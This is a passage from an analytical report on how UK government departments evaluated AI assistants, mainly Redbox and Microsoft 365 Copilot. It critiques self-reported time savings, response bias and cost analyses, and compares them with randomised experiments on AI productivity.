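| 0 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10 minutes lost | 6 minutes |

The diaries seem more likely to overstate the average saving than to understate it, because someone who has given up on a tool has little to write in a diary. But they could understate it if the busiest officials used Redbox the most and were the least willing to fill in the diary spreadsheet.

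The error grows when a department uses the diary average to calculate a total. Multiplying that average by all 200 users would give a saving of 100 hours, but if those who didn't reply saved nothing, the real total would be 40 hours.

The problem is realistic for DBT, since only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary in its Copilot study. The evaluators used chi-squared tests to check whether the 300 people who replied resembled the department as a whole. These tests show whether a group's make-up differs from the expected one by more than chance would explain. Volunteers had sent in 82% of the diaries although they held only about 70% of the licences. These figures imply that roughly 35% of volunteers replied, against 18% of the staff whom DBT had chosen at random.

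The team next checked whether this imbalance mattered, using Mann-Whitney U tests, which rank everyone's answers and check whether one group tends to rank higher. Volunteers and randomly chosen staff did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were, so the team decided not to give the under-represented group extra weight. That was reasonable given the result, but only about 54 diaries came from randomly chosen staff, so the test could have missed a modest difference. More importantly, the test included only people who replied, so it can't show whether randomly chosen officials who ignored the diary were less satisfied than those who filled it in. The evaluators warned that their respondents might be unrepresentative in ways they could not detect.

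DBT could investigate Redbox use more closely than Copilot use, because the evaluators could ask to see its copies of Redbox conversations, while Microsoft's dashboard gave it no data on individual Copilot users. The evaluators could have checked how often the people without diaries used Redbox. It would be fair to assume an average saving close to zero if those people had hardly logged in since January, but the diary average would be easier to defend if they had used the tool as often as everyone else. The evaluators could also have phoned 20 of these people at random and asked a few of the diary's questions.

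The Redbox trial's small size would also have limited any breakdown by task or type of user. The 300 Copilot diaries contained 1,424 tasks in 16 categories, but only 14 tasks involved scheduling and 17 involved reviewing code. The Redbox trial had about a fifth as many participants as the Copilot pilot had licences. Unless nearly all of them replied, figures for a single task, grade or profession would probably rest on a few people, and one unusual diary could change those figures substantially.

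### Interviews and usage records

Interviews can explain patterns in quantitative data. If policy officials saved less time than others, an interviewer could find out whether they got poor answers, spent a long time checking good ones, or worried about uploading sensitive papers, which a satisfaction score would not show. DBT would need a better search to fix poor answers, perhaps clearer citations to speed up checking, and reassurance about security to address worries about uploading.

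Interviews do not show how common a problem is. If three of 12 interviewees distrust the tool, that does not mean a quarter of all users do, especially when the evaluators chose those 12 to cover as many kinds of job as possible. The choice of interviewees can also repeat the bias of the diaries. In the Copilot study, DBT interviewed pilot participants who had returned a diary, so those who had ignored it could not explain why. DBT also interviewed six colleagues without Copilot, partly to find out whether they had noticed any effect on the work of people who had it. The Redbox plans mention interviews only with participants.

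Usage records cover everyone and do not depend on memory or goodwill. Evaluators can see from them whether people kept using Redbox after the novelty wore off, and which parts of the department used it most. But it is hard to tell from the records how useful that activity was. Ten questions in a row about one document might come from an official who is making good progress, or from one who keeps rephrasing a question because the answers are wrong. The evaluators would have to read the conversation to find out, and even then might not know whether the official used the final answer.

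### Staff with both Redbox and Copilot

The second phase was meant to show which tasks and which groups of staff each tool served best. DBT planned to use diaries and interviews to study the people who had access to both.

Having the same official use both Redbox and Copilot removes several sources of error from the comparison. If Redbox users saved more time than a separate group of Copilot users, the reason might only be that they wrote longer documents or had more experience with AI.

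However, the official still chooses which tool to use for each job. Someone might use Copilot for emails, saving five minutes each time, and Redbox for long reports, saving an hour. Redbox would then have a much higher average saving, even if Copilot might have done just as well with the reports. The evaluators could compare savings within a single type of task if they had enough examples of each. Better still, they could randomly assign which tool a person uses for each document. Chivite-Matthews and colleagues do not mention random assignment.

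Copilot users kept their diaries in November 2024, before the main Redbox trial began. People who had already used one assistant for weeks would have learned how to phrase requests and what to check, and would have brought those skills to Redbox. Practice could therefore also explain part of any advantage for Redbox. If the evaluators collected new diaries covering both tools in the same week, as their plan for these users seems to imply, they would have removed the difference in dates but not the effect of earlier experience with Copilot.

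### Costs and benefits

In its register entry, DBT promised a detailed cost-benefit analysis, but the evaluators' post refers to a cost-effectiveness analysis as part of the comparison with Copilot. A cost-benefit analysis weighs costs against the monetary value of the benefits, while a cost-effectiveness analysis compares how much different options cost to achieve the same outcome.

A cost-effectiveness analysis gives the cost per unit of benefit. As a hypothetical example, if a tool costs £100,000 and saves 5,000 hours, each hour saved costs £20. DBT could use such a figure to choose between Redbox and Copilot without deciding what an hour of an official's time is worth. A cost-benefit analysis puts a value on that hour to compare benefits with costs directly. At £30 an hour, the 5,000 hours are worth £150,000, and the department gains £50,000. But if officials spend only half of the saved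 time on useful work, the benefit falls to £75,000 and the department loses £25,000. The result can therefore depend heavily on what the analysis assumes people do with the time.

The number of users also matters. A department pays for Copilot by the licence, but most of the cost of an in-house tool is the team that builds and maintains it, which changes little between 200 users and 2,000. Suppose the team costs £600,000 a year, each user adds £100 in computing, and a commercial licence costs £200 (again, invented figures). With 200 users, the in-house tool costs £3,100 per person. At 6,000 users it costs £200, the same as the licence, and beyond that it is cheaper. A useful analysis would give the cost for several numbers of users, because one based only on the size of the trial would make Redbox look very expensive, while one that assumed everyone in the department would adopt it might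 make it look cheap.

An evaluation should also count the harm from errors, which is especially hard to estimate. If Redbox saves 200 people a little time each week but contributes to one bad mistake in a trade negotiation, the mistake could outweigh all the time saved. A four-month trial with 200 people is unlikely to include such a rare event, and if it did, the participants might not trace the mistake back to Redbox.

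DBT had not finished the equivalent work on Copilot when it published that evaluation in August 2025. It left out value for money because it was still assessing it, and it was still developing a way to put a price on the environmental impact.

### The published report and the decision to continue

BIST's summary lists the published report's contents as a description of the tool and the trial, and the evaluation's aims, methods, findings and conclusions. The subjects it names (benefits, challenges and staff attitudes to AI) closely match those of the exploratory first phase. BIST mentions neither Copilot nor a cost analysis, but its summary is only a few lines long and could easily have omitted them.

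The department decided to keep the tool before the evaluation was published. It had arranged for the existing team to run Redbox until the end of April 2025, and left senior leaders to decide whether to go further, for example by admitting more users or paying for better models. Clark's answer to Parliament on 16 May shows that DBT was still running it then. The leaders may well have seen early results, since the evaluators say that one purpose of their work was to inform this sort of decision.

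People outside the department had no such access. In February 2026, Dennen and Chernbumroong, writing about DBT Assist, advised other parts of government to measure carefully before claiming efficiency gains. BIST published the evaluation of the original trial nearly eight months later.

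## The department's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot

The team that evaluated Redbox also tested M365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, in the same department. DBT had 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, as part of a cross-government trial that gave licences to 20,000 employees (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). DBT published its evaluation on 28 August 2025, 13 months before the one for Redbox (Department for Business and Trade, *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot*, 2025).

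M365 Copilot is a chatbot in the web browser and a set of AI functions inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and other programs. An official can use it to summarise a chain of emails without leaving Outlook, or to write up a Teams meeting. Its answers can draw on the internet and any work content the user has permission to open.

### How the evaluators tested it

Most of the figures come from the diaries of 300 licence holders, a mix of volunteers and randomly chosen staff. They returned most of the diaries in the week of 17 to 23 November 2024.

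In February 2025 the evaluators interviewed 13 of the people who had returned diaries, each from a different type of role. They also held a focus group with five colleagues who didn't have Copilot, and a sixth sent comments by email. Between 24 February and 5 March, another 11 staff did set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, while a researcher watched.

The Department for Business and Trade describes part of this design as "evidence-without-a-counterfactual". A counterfactual is what would have happened without the tool. The evaluators collected no data from participants before they received Copilot, and included colleagues without it only in the focus group and the set tasks. They could therefore learn a lot about how people used Copilot and felt about it, but much less about how it changed the department's work.

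The published evaluation does not include the cost-benefit analysis that Chivite-Matthews and colleagues had announced, which was also to cover environmental costs and risks to the department. One option for estimating the environmental costs was to combine Microsoft's usage figures, the mix of tasks in the diaries and published estimates of the electricity each type of task uses, then convert the total into money. Thomas and Woolgar (2025) wrote in a blog post of 25 September, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, that the work on value for money and environmental impact was still going on.

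### Use and satisfaction

On an average working day, 30% of licence holders used Copilot, and half used it on 8 October, the busiest day of the pilot. They took an average of 72 actions each over the three months, or 1.14 per working day, which is fairly light use. The most common tasks in the diaries were transcribing or summarising meetings (234 entries), writing emails (167) and summarising emails and other messages (153).

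In the diaries, 72% of people were satisfied with Copilot overall, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied, and 19% skipped the question. Among those who gave a rating, about 89% were satisfied. When asked how likely they were to recommend Copilot on a scale from 0 to 10, 49% answered 9 or 10 and 18% answered 6 or less.

Ratings for individual tasks varied more. People were satisfied in 54% of entries for presentations and 57% for scheduling, compared with at least 74% for every other type of task.

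### Time saved on each type of task

The table gives the average hours saved for 11 of the 16 types of task. The last two columns include the evaluators' adjustments for discarded output and for extra tasks that people did only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Entries | Before adjustment | Adjusted for discarded output | Adjusted for extra tasks too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
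| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Searching for existing information | 56 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 81 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing emails | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
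| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

DBT concluded that Copilot saved the most time on written tasks, but this depends on the adjustments. Before them, brainstorming and data analysis ranked highest, and drafting was level with generating images. Drafting ranked first afterwards because the adjustments reduced its figure so little. People mostly used the drafts, and they would have had to write most of the documents anyway. The time saved on editing fell from 1.6 hours to 0.4 in the last column, which suggests that people did a good deal of editing they would otherwise have skipped.

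An LLM is well suited to drafting because it is designed to produce text, and even an imperfect draft can be useful. Some people changed Copilot's drafts heavily and still found them a helpful start. Mistakes matter more in scheduling, because the organiser has to start again if Copilot proposes a time when two people are busy. Copilot saved no time on scheduling even before the adjustments, and people then discarded some of the results.

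Images are different, because users thought Copilot produced them much faster than they could have themselves. But they discarded many of the images, and made others only because they had the tool. Adding a picture to a slide that would otherwise have had none takes extra time, however quickly Copilot produces it. The amount of time lost on images and scheduling is very uncertain, because there were only 22 entries for images and 14 for scheduling.

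Multiplying the adjusted average time saved on each of the 16 types of task by its number of entries gives a total of roughly 600 hours, or about two hours that week for each person who returned a diary. Meetings and drafting account for half of the total. If the licence holders who didn't reply saved no time, the average across all licence holders falls to about 40 minutes.

### Checking the diaries with observed tasks

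The diaries rely on guesses about how long a task would have taken without Copilot, whereas in the observed tasks a researcher timed people working without it. The scores are also a fairer guide to quality than users' own opinions, because the marker did not know who had used Copilot.

Six people analysed an invented dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide for senior staff. The other five summarised the similarities and differences between two reports, then wrote a short email about them. Three people in each set had Copilot. The scores run from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect), and the times are in minutes and seconds:

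| Task | Time with / without Copilot | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Copilot did best at summarising, where its users finished about 29 minutes sooner and scored higher for accuracy and quality. This broadly agrees with the diaries, in which summarising research saved 0.8 hours (48 minutes).

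The diary and observed results match less closely for the other tasks. In the diaries, using Copilot for data analysis saved over half an hour, but in the observed task Copilot users were slower and made more mistakes. Copilot users also produced slides nearly eight minutes faster, but the slides were far less accurate.

The evaluators considered the results for emails similar because both savings were small, but the estimated saving was 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, while the observed saving was 13 seconds. The observed email was short, so there was little time to save. People may also overestimate how long they would take to write an email themselves.

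The Department for Business and Trade concluded that the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries, and that bias therefore had only a small effect on the time savings. This conclusion is too generous because only the summarising task clearly supports it. The observed sample is also too small to correct the diaries. Only two people summarised the reports without Copilot, and their average of 41 minutes 34 seconds could mean that one took 23 minutes and the other an hour. The evaluators warned that differences in skill might explain some of the results.

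### Hallucinations and checking

Twenty-two per cent of people said Copilot had presented false or misleading information as fact at some time during the pilot, 43% said it had not and 11% were unsure. Most of the rest did not answer. These figures measure how many people noticed at least one hallucination, not how often Copilot's answers were wrong. Interviewees who used Copilot only to improve the tone and grammar of their own emails did not encounter hallucinations, which makes sense because they had supplied the facts.

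Most interviewees checked Copilot's work regularly, but some were less thorough when they weren't going to share it. Participants also recorded in their diaries whether checking took more or less time than it would have without Copilot. It took less time in 51% of entries about writing emails, but more time in 30% of entries about presentations and 29% of entries about reviewing code. Quicker checking could mean that the text needed fewer corrections or that people read it less carefully, and the diary entries don't show which.

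### Differences between groups of staff

Neurodivergent staff, such as those with dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff and more likely to recommend it. One user with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". A user with a hearing disability found meetings tiring to follow, but could relax a little because Copilot kept a record of what people said. Some non-native English speakers also reported benefits, including more professional writing.

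The statistical evidence for neurodivergent staff is weaker than these accounts. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. The evaluators counted anything below 0.1 as significant, a looser limit than the usual 0.05. The P value was 0.035 for recommending Copilot and 0.0998, just under the limit, for satisfaction. The evaluators ran 14 such tests on health conditions and disabilities and got three significant results, but they could expect one or two by chance.

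People who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied too, whereas the department's training sessions made little difference. The evaluators concluded that self-led training was more effective at raising satisfaction. They may be right, but people who already liked Copilot probably spent more time experimenting with it. DBT could have tested their conclusion by encouraging a random half of licence holders to set aside two hours for practice.

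Thomas and Woolgar write that human resources and commercial staff may benefit more from Copilot than policy and legal staff. They base this mainly on the interviews, which included one person from each type of role but nobody from a legal one. The concern is still plausible, because one interviewee who dealt with legal text said that every word had to be right, and policy work often depends on context that is not in any document. This matters for DBT because policy papers, trade agreements and legal texts were the sort of material that staff uploaded to Redbox.

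### Time saved and productivity

DBT's best-known conclusion is that it "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". Productivity is the amount of useful work someone produces per paid hour. Suppose an official writes five briefings in a 35-hour week, and Copilot saves two of those hours. Productivity rises by about 6% if the official uses them to start a sixth briefing, but stays the same if the official does no work in that time, because the department still gets five briefings for 35 paid hours.

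Some interviewees spent the time they saved on policy and strategic thinking, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. Training may help later and a walk may do the official good, but neither adds to that week's output. Time savings can also be lost later in the process, for example when a briefing is ready an hour early but then waits two days for approval.

The evaluators were poorly placed to detect a gain in productivity. Productivity was one of the study's three themes, but the questions under it were about time savings and extra work. The evaluators acknowledged that they had collected little data on whether the time savings raised productivity, because this was not a key aim. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement, but there were only six of them. Two hours is also only about 6% of a 35-hour week, and few people would notice a change that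 small in a colleague's output.

DBT therefore lacked evidence that Copilot affected productivity, but it had not shown that Copilot had no effect. It would probably have reached the same conclusion whether productivity had risen slightly or not at all. Ruling out a worthwhile effect would have required a precise measurement. If DBT had compared the output of teams with and without Copilot and found a difference somewhere between −1% and +1%, it could reasonably have concluded that Copilot made almost no difference. A range from −10% to +15% would have been too wide to show whether Copilot helped. The same lack of evidence means that multiplying the hours in the diaries by officials' pay does not establish a gain.

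### How people responded

Some press coverage made a stronger claim than the evaluators had. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) had "no productivity improvement" in its headline, although the article quoted DBT's more careful wording. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* kept to "no evidence of productivity gains". Two weeks after the Civil Service World article, Thomas and Woolgar published a post that described the time savings and high satisfaction but did not mention productivity or hallucinations.

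Microsoft does not seem to have replied publicly to DBT's findings. In a statement about the Department for Work and Pensions' separate trial, quoted in Markson's *Copilot trial*, the company said that Copilot "turns minutes saved into impact delivered", but DBT had found no good evidence that this happened.

DBT said its findings would inform internal recommendations. Other departments carried on with Copilot. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 trial* presents its research as building on DBT's pilot. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reports that HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, invested in 32,000 licences.

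### Buying an assistant or building one

M365 Copilot and Redbox could both summarise a report or draft a letter, but they suited different parts of an official's work. The three most common uses of Copilot, which together made up 39% of diary entries, involved meetings, emails and other messages. Copilot is built into Teams and Outlook, which helps with these tasks. Redbox handled only text, so it could not transcribe a meeting, and officials had to leave Outlook to get its help with an email.

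Drafting documents, summarising research and searching for information are closer to what Redbox was for. They made up only 15% of the Copilot entries but were among the tasks that saved the most time. A separate tool can therefore be worthwhile even if people use it less often, provided it does these longer jobs better than the assistant they already have in Word.

Copilot can use any file its user is allowed to open, so users don't have to upload documents. But if someone has shared a confidential file too widely, its contents could appear in Copilot's answer to a colleague. Redbox users had to choose and upload their own documents, which took longer but made it clearer what an answer was based on.

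The Department for Business and Trade had approved Redbox for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material, so Redbox users had a simple rule to follow. Copilot users were less sure what rules applied to them. Some confused M365 Copilot with Copilot Chat, a separate Microsoft chatbot that they could also use, and one had held back from using Copilot for fear that the information might be sensitive. Clearer guidance could resolve much of this confusion without a new tool.

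Microsoft's UK list price for M365 Copilot was £277.20 per user per year on top of existing subscriptions, according to Verdict, which estimated that the government could probably get a discount of about 20%. DBT has not published what it paid. At the list price, 1,000 licences would cost £277,200 a year. If an hour of an official's time is worth £30, a licence pays for itself once it frees a little over nine hours a year for useful work, or about 12 minutes a week. Even an average saving of 40 minutes a week would be enough if officials used about a third of it for useful work. But this calculation relies on officials' own estimates of time saved, and leaves out training, environmental impact and any harm from errors.

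With Redbox, DBT paid for a development team instead of licences, which gave it more control. Its developers could change how the search worked, add a feature for one profession, or look up a conversation to find out why an answer was wrong. With Copilot, Microsoft makes most of those decisions and can raise the price, but it also keeps the product up to date.

Dennen and Chernbumroong argue that the most valuable AI tools in government are designed for a particular profession and connect to the department's own systems. They have an interest in this view because they work on such a tool, but some Copilot users also asked for this kind of connection. Few of those users knew that DBT was testing other AI tools, and most could not say which one would be best for their role.

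## Larger government trials and how far self-reported time savings can be trusted

DBT was one of 12 organisations in the cross-government trial of M365 Copilot, which ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system and Jobcentres, also took part, and its own trial continued until March 2025. Each trial produced a widely quoted figure for minutes saved per day, based on staff's own estimates.

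### The cross-government trial

The Government Digital Service surveyed users towards the end of the trial and received 7,115 replies, about 36% of the 20,000 licence holders. Respondents estimated their average daily time saving by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The service calculated an average of 26 minutes by counting each answer as the midpoint of its range, or as 60 minutes for the top range. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day.

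There was no comparison group, so the 26-minute figure depends entirely on how well people could imagine their day without Copilot. The 60-minute cap on answers makes the average too low if some people saved two hours. But the lowest possible answer was no saving, so people could not report that Copilot had slowed them down. Users in this survey estimated that they saved nine minutes on scheduling meetings, whereas DBT's diaries showed that scheduling took longer.

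Respondents were probably keener on Copilot than the other licence holders. Only 2% had never used it, and 82% used it at least several times a week. Microsoft's usage dashboard showed that about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those who didn't reply saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 falls from 26 minutes to about nine.

The Government Digital Service lists several limits of its trial. Christmas disrupted the last month, some organisations took until the end of October to hand out all their licences, support for users varied, and Microsoft kept adding features. It also could not establish how people spent the time they saved, and it advised readers to consider self-reported savings alongside other research. It concluded that none of this changed the positive outcome. The list omits non-response, which could change the average reported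 saving more than the Christmas disruption.

### From minutes a day to weeks a year

The calculation behind the yearly figure is:

days saved per year = minutes saved per day × working days per year ÷ (60 × hours in a working day)

The Government Digital Service equates 26 minutes saved per day with 13 working days per year, but does not state the length of its working year. The figure would be consistent with a year of 225 days of 7.5 hours, since 26 minutes a day over 225 days is 97.5 hours, or 13 working days. On these assumptions, each minute saved per day adds up to half a working day per year.

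*Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, the UK government's press release of 2 June 2025, converted the 13 days into "nearly 2 working weeks". Thirteen working days are 2.6 working weeks, so the headline understated the savings users had reported, probably because the press office divided by seven instead of five. The press release also equated the savings of all 20,000 people with 1,130 full years of work, which implies 230 working days in a year and confirms that the 13 days were working days.

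A bigger problem with the 1,130-year figure is that only 7,115 people answered the survey, while a note to the press release describes the savings as an average across the full 20,000. The same calculation for respondents alone gives about 400 years. The other 730 or so depend on the assumption that people who didn't reply saved just as much.

The conversion also assumes that a saving reported after three months continues all year, including on days when someone has little for Copilot to do. And it adds up minutes that may be too scattered to use. An official who saves two minutes on each of 13 emails has saved 26 minutes, but may not get a free half-hour for anything else. DBT found no evidence that its staff's time savings had raised productivity.

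### The Department for Work and Pensions trial

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 3,549 central office staff, and none to frontline staff in Jobcentres. Staff volunteered or colleagues nominated them, and the department gave out licences first come, first served. According to *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the evaluators surveyed every licence holder in February 2025 and received 1,716 replies (48%). In March they surveyed 9,300 staff without licences, picked at random to match the users' grades and business areas, and 2,535 replied (27%).

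This comparison group improved on the cross-government trial because people without Copilot could report how long they actually spent on their work. The evaluators measured time spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, using six time ranges. They counted the bottom of each range, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. They then used regression to estimate the difference between the two groups while holding other measured characteristics constant.

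The particular version, seemingly unrelated regression, estimates several outcomes together, in this case time, job satisfaction and satisfaction with the quality of one's work. It allows for the possibility that something the survey missed, such as a good manager, affects all three. This can make estimates more precise, but it does not correct for the fact that enthusiasts volunteered. For that, the evaluators relied on control variables, which they added step by step:

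| Characteristics held constant | Estimated saving (minutes a day) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 to 12 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 | 9 to 14 |
| The same, plus interest in AI | 19 | 17 to 22 |
| The same, plus experience with AI tools | 19 | 17 to 22 |

The evaluators committed to the last version before they collected any data, so they did not pick the most flattering result. But the headline saving of 19 minutes depends on controlling for interest in AI. Without that control, the saving is 10 to 12 minutes.

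DWP suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, for instance because they like to refine their emails, and that this hides part of Copilot's effect in the simpler comparisons. That is possible, but the evaluators measured people's initial interest after months of the trial, and users who had come to like Copilot may have remembered being keener than they were. The two groups also differed more on initial interest than on anything else in the survey, which makes the adjustment fragile. The confidence interval of 17 to 22 minutes covers only chance variation in the sample, so the jump from 11 to 19 minutes is a better indication of how uncertain the estimate is.

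It is also unclear what the 19-minute figure measures. DWP presents it as the total daily saving across the eight tasks, but defines the outcome as an average across them. Its estimates for individual tasks range from nine minutes for meeting notes to 25 for emails and 26 for searching, and the average of all eight is 19.4. If 19 minutes is the saving per task, the total comes to 155 minutes a day. Users reported much less when DWP asked them directly how much time Copilot had saved them per day in the past week, with only 30% answering more than an hour.

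The evaluators used the bottom of each time range, which may explain part of this. Suppose a Copilot user spends 29 minutes a day on email and a colleague without it spends 31. If one range ends at 30 minutes and the next begins there, the evaluators would count them as 15 and 30, and a two-minute difference would become 15 minutes. This method gives a cautious figure for the time each group spends, but not necessarily for the difference between the groups.

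DWP does not convert its result into a yearly figure. On the assumptions that fit the cross-government trial, saving 19 minutes a day would add up to 9.5 working days a year, and the 10 minutes a day from the simplest comparison would add up to five days.

The evaluators acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They had no survey from before the trial, they did not allocate licences at random, and people with good experiences may have been more likely to reply. They also warn that users may have exaggerated because they wanted to keep Copilot. In the same survey, 77% said they were "extremely interested" in having their licence extended.

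### The 56 minutes a day

A third figure, 56 minutes saved a day, often appears beside the other two, but it concerns developers and engineers using AI tools that suggest and write computer code. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) covers their use of GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist between November 2024 and February 2025. The service made 2,500 licences available, and staff in about 50 public bodies took up 1,273, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*.

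*Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) quotes the main warnings from the trial's report. The trial surveyed people at the start, middle and end but did not track individuals between surveys, which made it hard to compare changes over time. Answers about different tasks might also overlap. For instance, a developer who asks for an example of some code could count the same ten minutes under both searching and writing. Optimism might also have led people to overestimate the time they saved, according to the report.

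Only 39% of users thought their productivity would fall if they lost the tool, which also fits badly with a saving of nearly an hour a day. Even so, in *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025), the Government Digital Service encouraged departments to base their business cases on the trial.

The warning about overlap suggests that the 56 minutes is a sum of savings on separate tasks. The 26 minutes came from a single question about the whole day, and the 19 minutes came from comparing two groups. The three numbers therefore can't show that coding assistants save twice as much time as M365 Copilot.

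### Expected and measured savings on short tasks

Surveys and diaries rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this by deciding at random who uses AI and timing everyone.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, did this in a series of experiments with 2,691 American adults. They wrote 24 tasks that a person can finish alone in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a 200-word story in one sentence. For the comparison of times, 600 people made predictions and 1,001 did the tasks, with 307 people in both groups. Those who did the tasks worked either alone or with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while a hidden timer recorded them. These were the average times in seconds:

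| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Measured | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

The measured saving was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, people were ten seconds slower with AI. Writing the request took 48.7 seconds on average, more than half of the total time with AI. Many people could have finished an easy task themselves in that time.

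People predicted quite well how long they would take without AI, but misjudged how long they would take with it. This is mildly encouraging for diaries like the one planned for Redbox, because users have to imagine only the time without the tool. The cross-government survey is more prone to error, because users had to estimate the difference as a single figure, averaged over many days.

Yu and colleagues compared measured times with forecasts, though, while officials in the government trials were looking back at work they had already done. In another of the experiments, with 592 people, experience with AI reinforced the mistake. People who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely to agree that working alone was faster, and they chose AI for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had worked alone. Two tasks in one sitting are very different from three months in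 an office, but the result suggests that people do not automatically learn how much time a tool saves by using it.

Using AI made the tasks feel easier. In the timed experiment, people who worked with it rated their mental effort at 1.74 out of 7, compared with 2.36 for those who worked alone. DWP's interviewees also described a lighter mental load. People who say that AI helps may therefore be right that it reduces effort but wrong about how much time it saves, in which case a survey that covers only time will record the reduced effort as time saved.

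### Two-hour tasks

The best-known evidence on longer professional work, and on what people believe afterwards about the time AI saved them, comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It involved 16 programmers working on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one.

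Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that would mean believing it took 80 minutes with AI when it took 119.

The programmers logged their own time, usually while recording their screens, so this study also used self-reports of a kind. But they logged each task separately, and the researchers compared those times with the times for other tasks done without AI, so nobody had to guess how long a task would have taken without it. DBT's diaries also had separate entries for each task, but no actual times for work done without AI.

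The 19% slowdown is an average with a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages across tasks. The data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, so even a careful experiment can leave a department unsure how often a tool is worth using.

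The slowdown is probably out of date. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the earlier study, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the real speedup was probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, though this may partly reflect METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

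The gap of nearly 40 percentage points between belief and measurement comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025, so subtracting it from every survey would be wrong. But it does show that skilled professionals can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, after months of using it on work they know well.

### Measured savings in design and office work

Other experiments have found clear savings. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised experiment with a tool that turns written requests into designs, participants with AI finished about 20% sooner on average. AI saved 27% and 32% of the time on two of the three tasks and had no clear effect on the third.

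The closest evidence to the government trials comes from a study of M365 Copilot itself. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms for six months. A randomly chosen half received Copilot. Microsoft's software logged when the workers read emails, attended meetings and worked on documents, so the study did not rely on their own estimates.

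Access to Copilot reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, or about 16 minutes per working day. For people who used it in more than half of the weeks, the reduction was 3.6 hours a week, or about 43 minutes per working day. There was some evidence that regular users completed documents 5% to 25% faster. Time spent in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most often there.

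These results make the government figures more believable. A reduction of 16 minutes a day on email, averaged over everyone with access, is well below DWP's estimate of 25 minutes but not trivial. If workers also save a few minutes a day on documents, a total saving of around 20 minutes a day seems possible for a similar group.

The logs are also limited, because Dillon and colleagues could not see what the emails said and so could not tell whether people dealt with them as well as before. They did not measure output either. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, and the firms had wanted to adopt Copilot early, so their staff may have been more receptive to it than the average civil servant.

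### The case for asking people

Surveys cost little and can cover a whole organisation. The Government Digital Service heard from users in 14 professions within three months, whereas METR needed screen recordings and paid professionals to study 16 people. METR (2026) itself surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and defended the method as cheap, broad and able to answer questions that other methods can't.

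Self-reports provided some of the most useful information in the government trials. In DWP's Copilot trial, 89% of users said they had put the time they saved into other work tasks. One user, whom Microsoft's logs would have recorded as active, had to check that Copilot's output was relevant and felt it would have been better to do the job by hand from the start.

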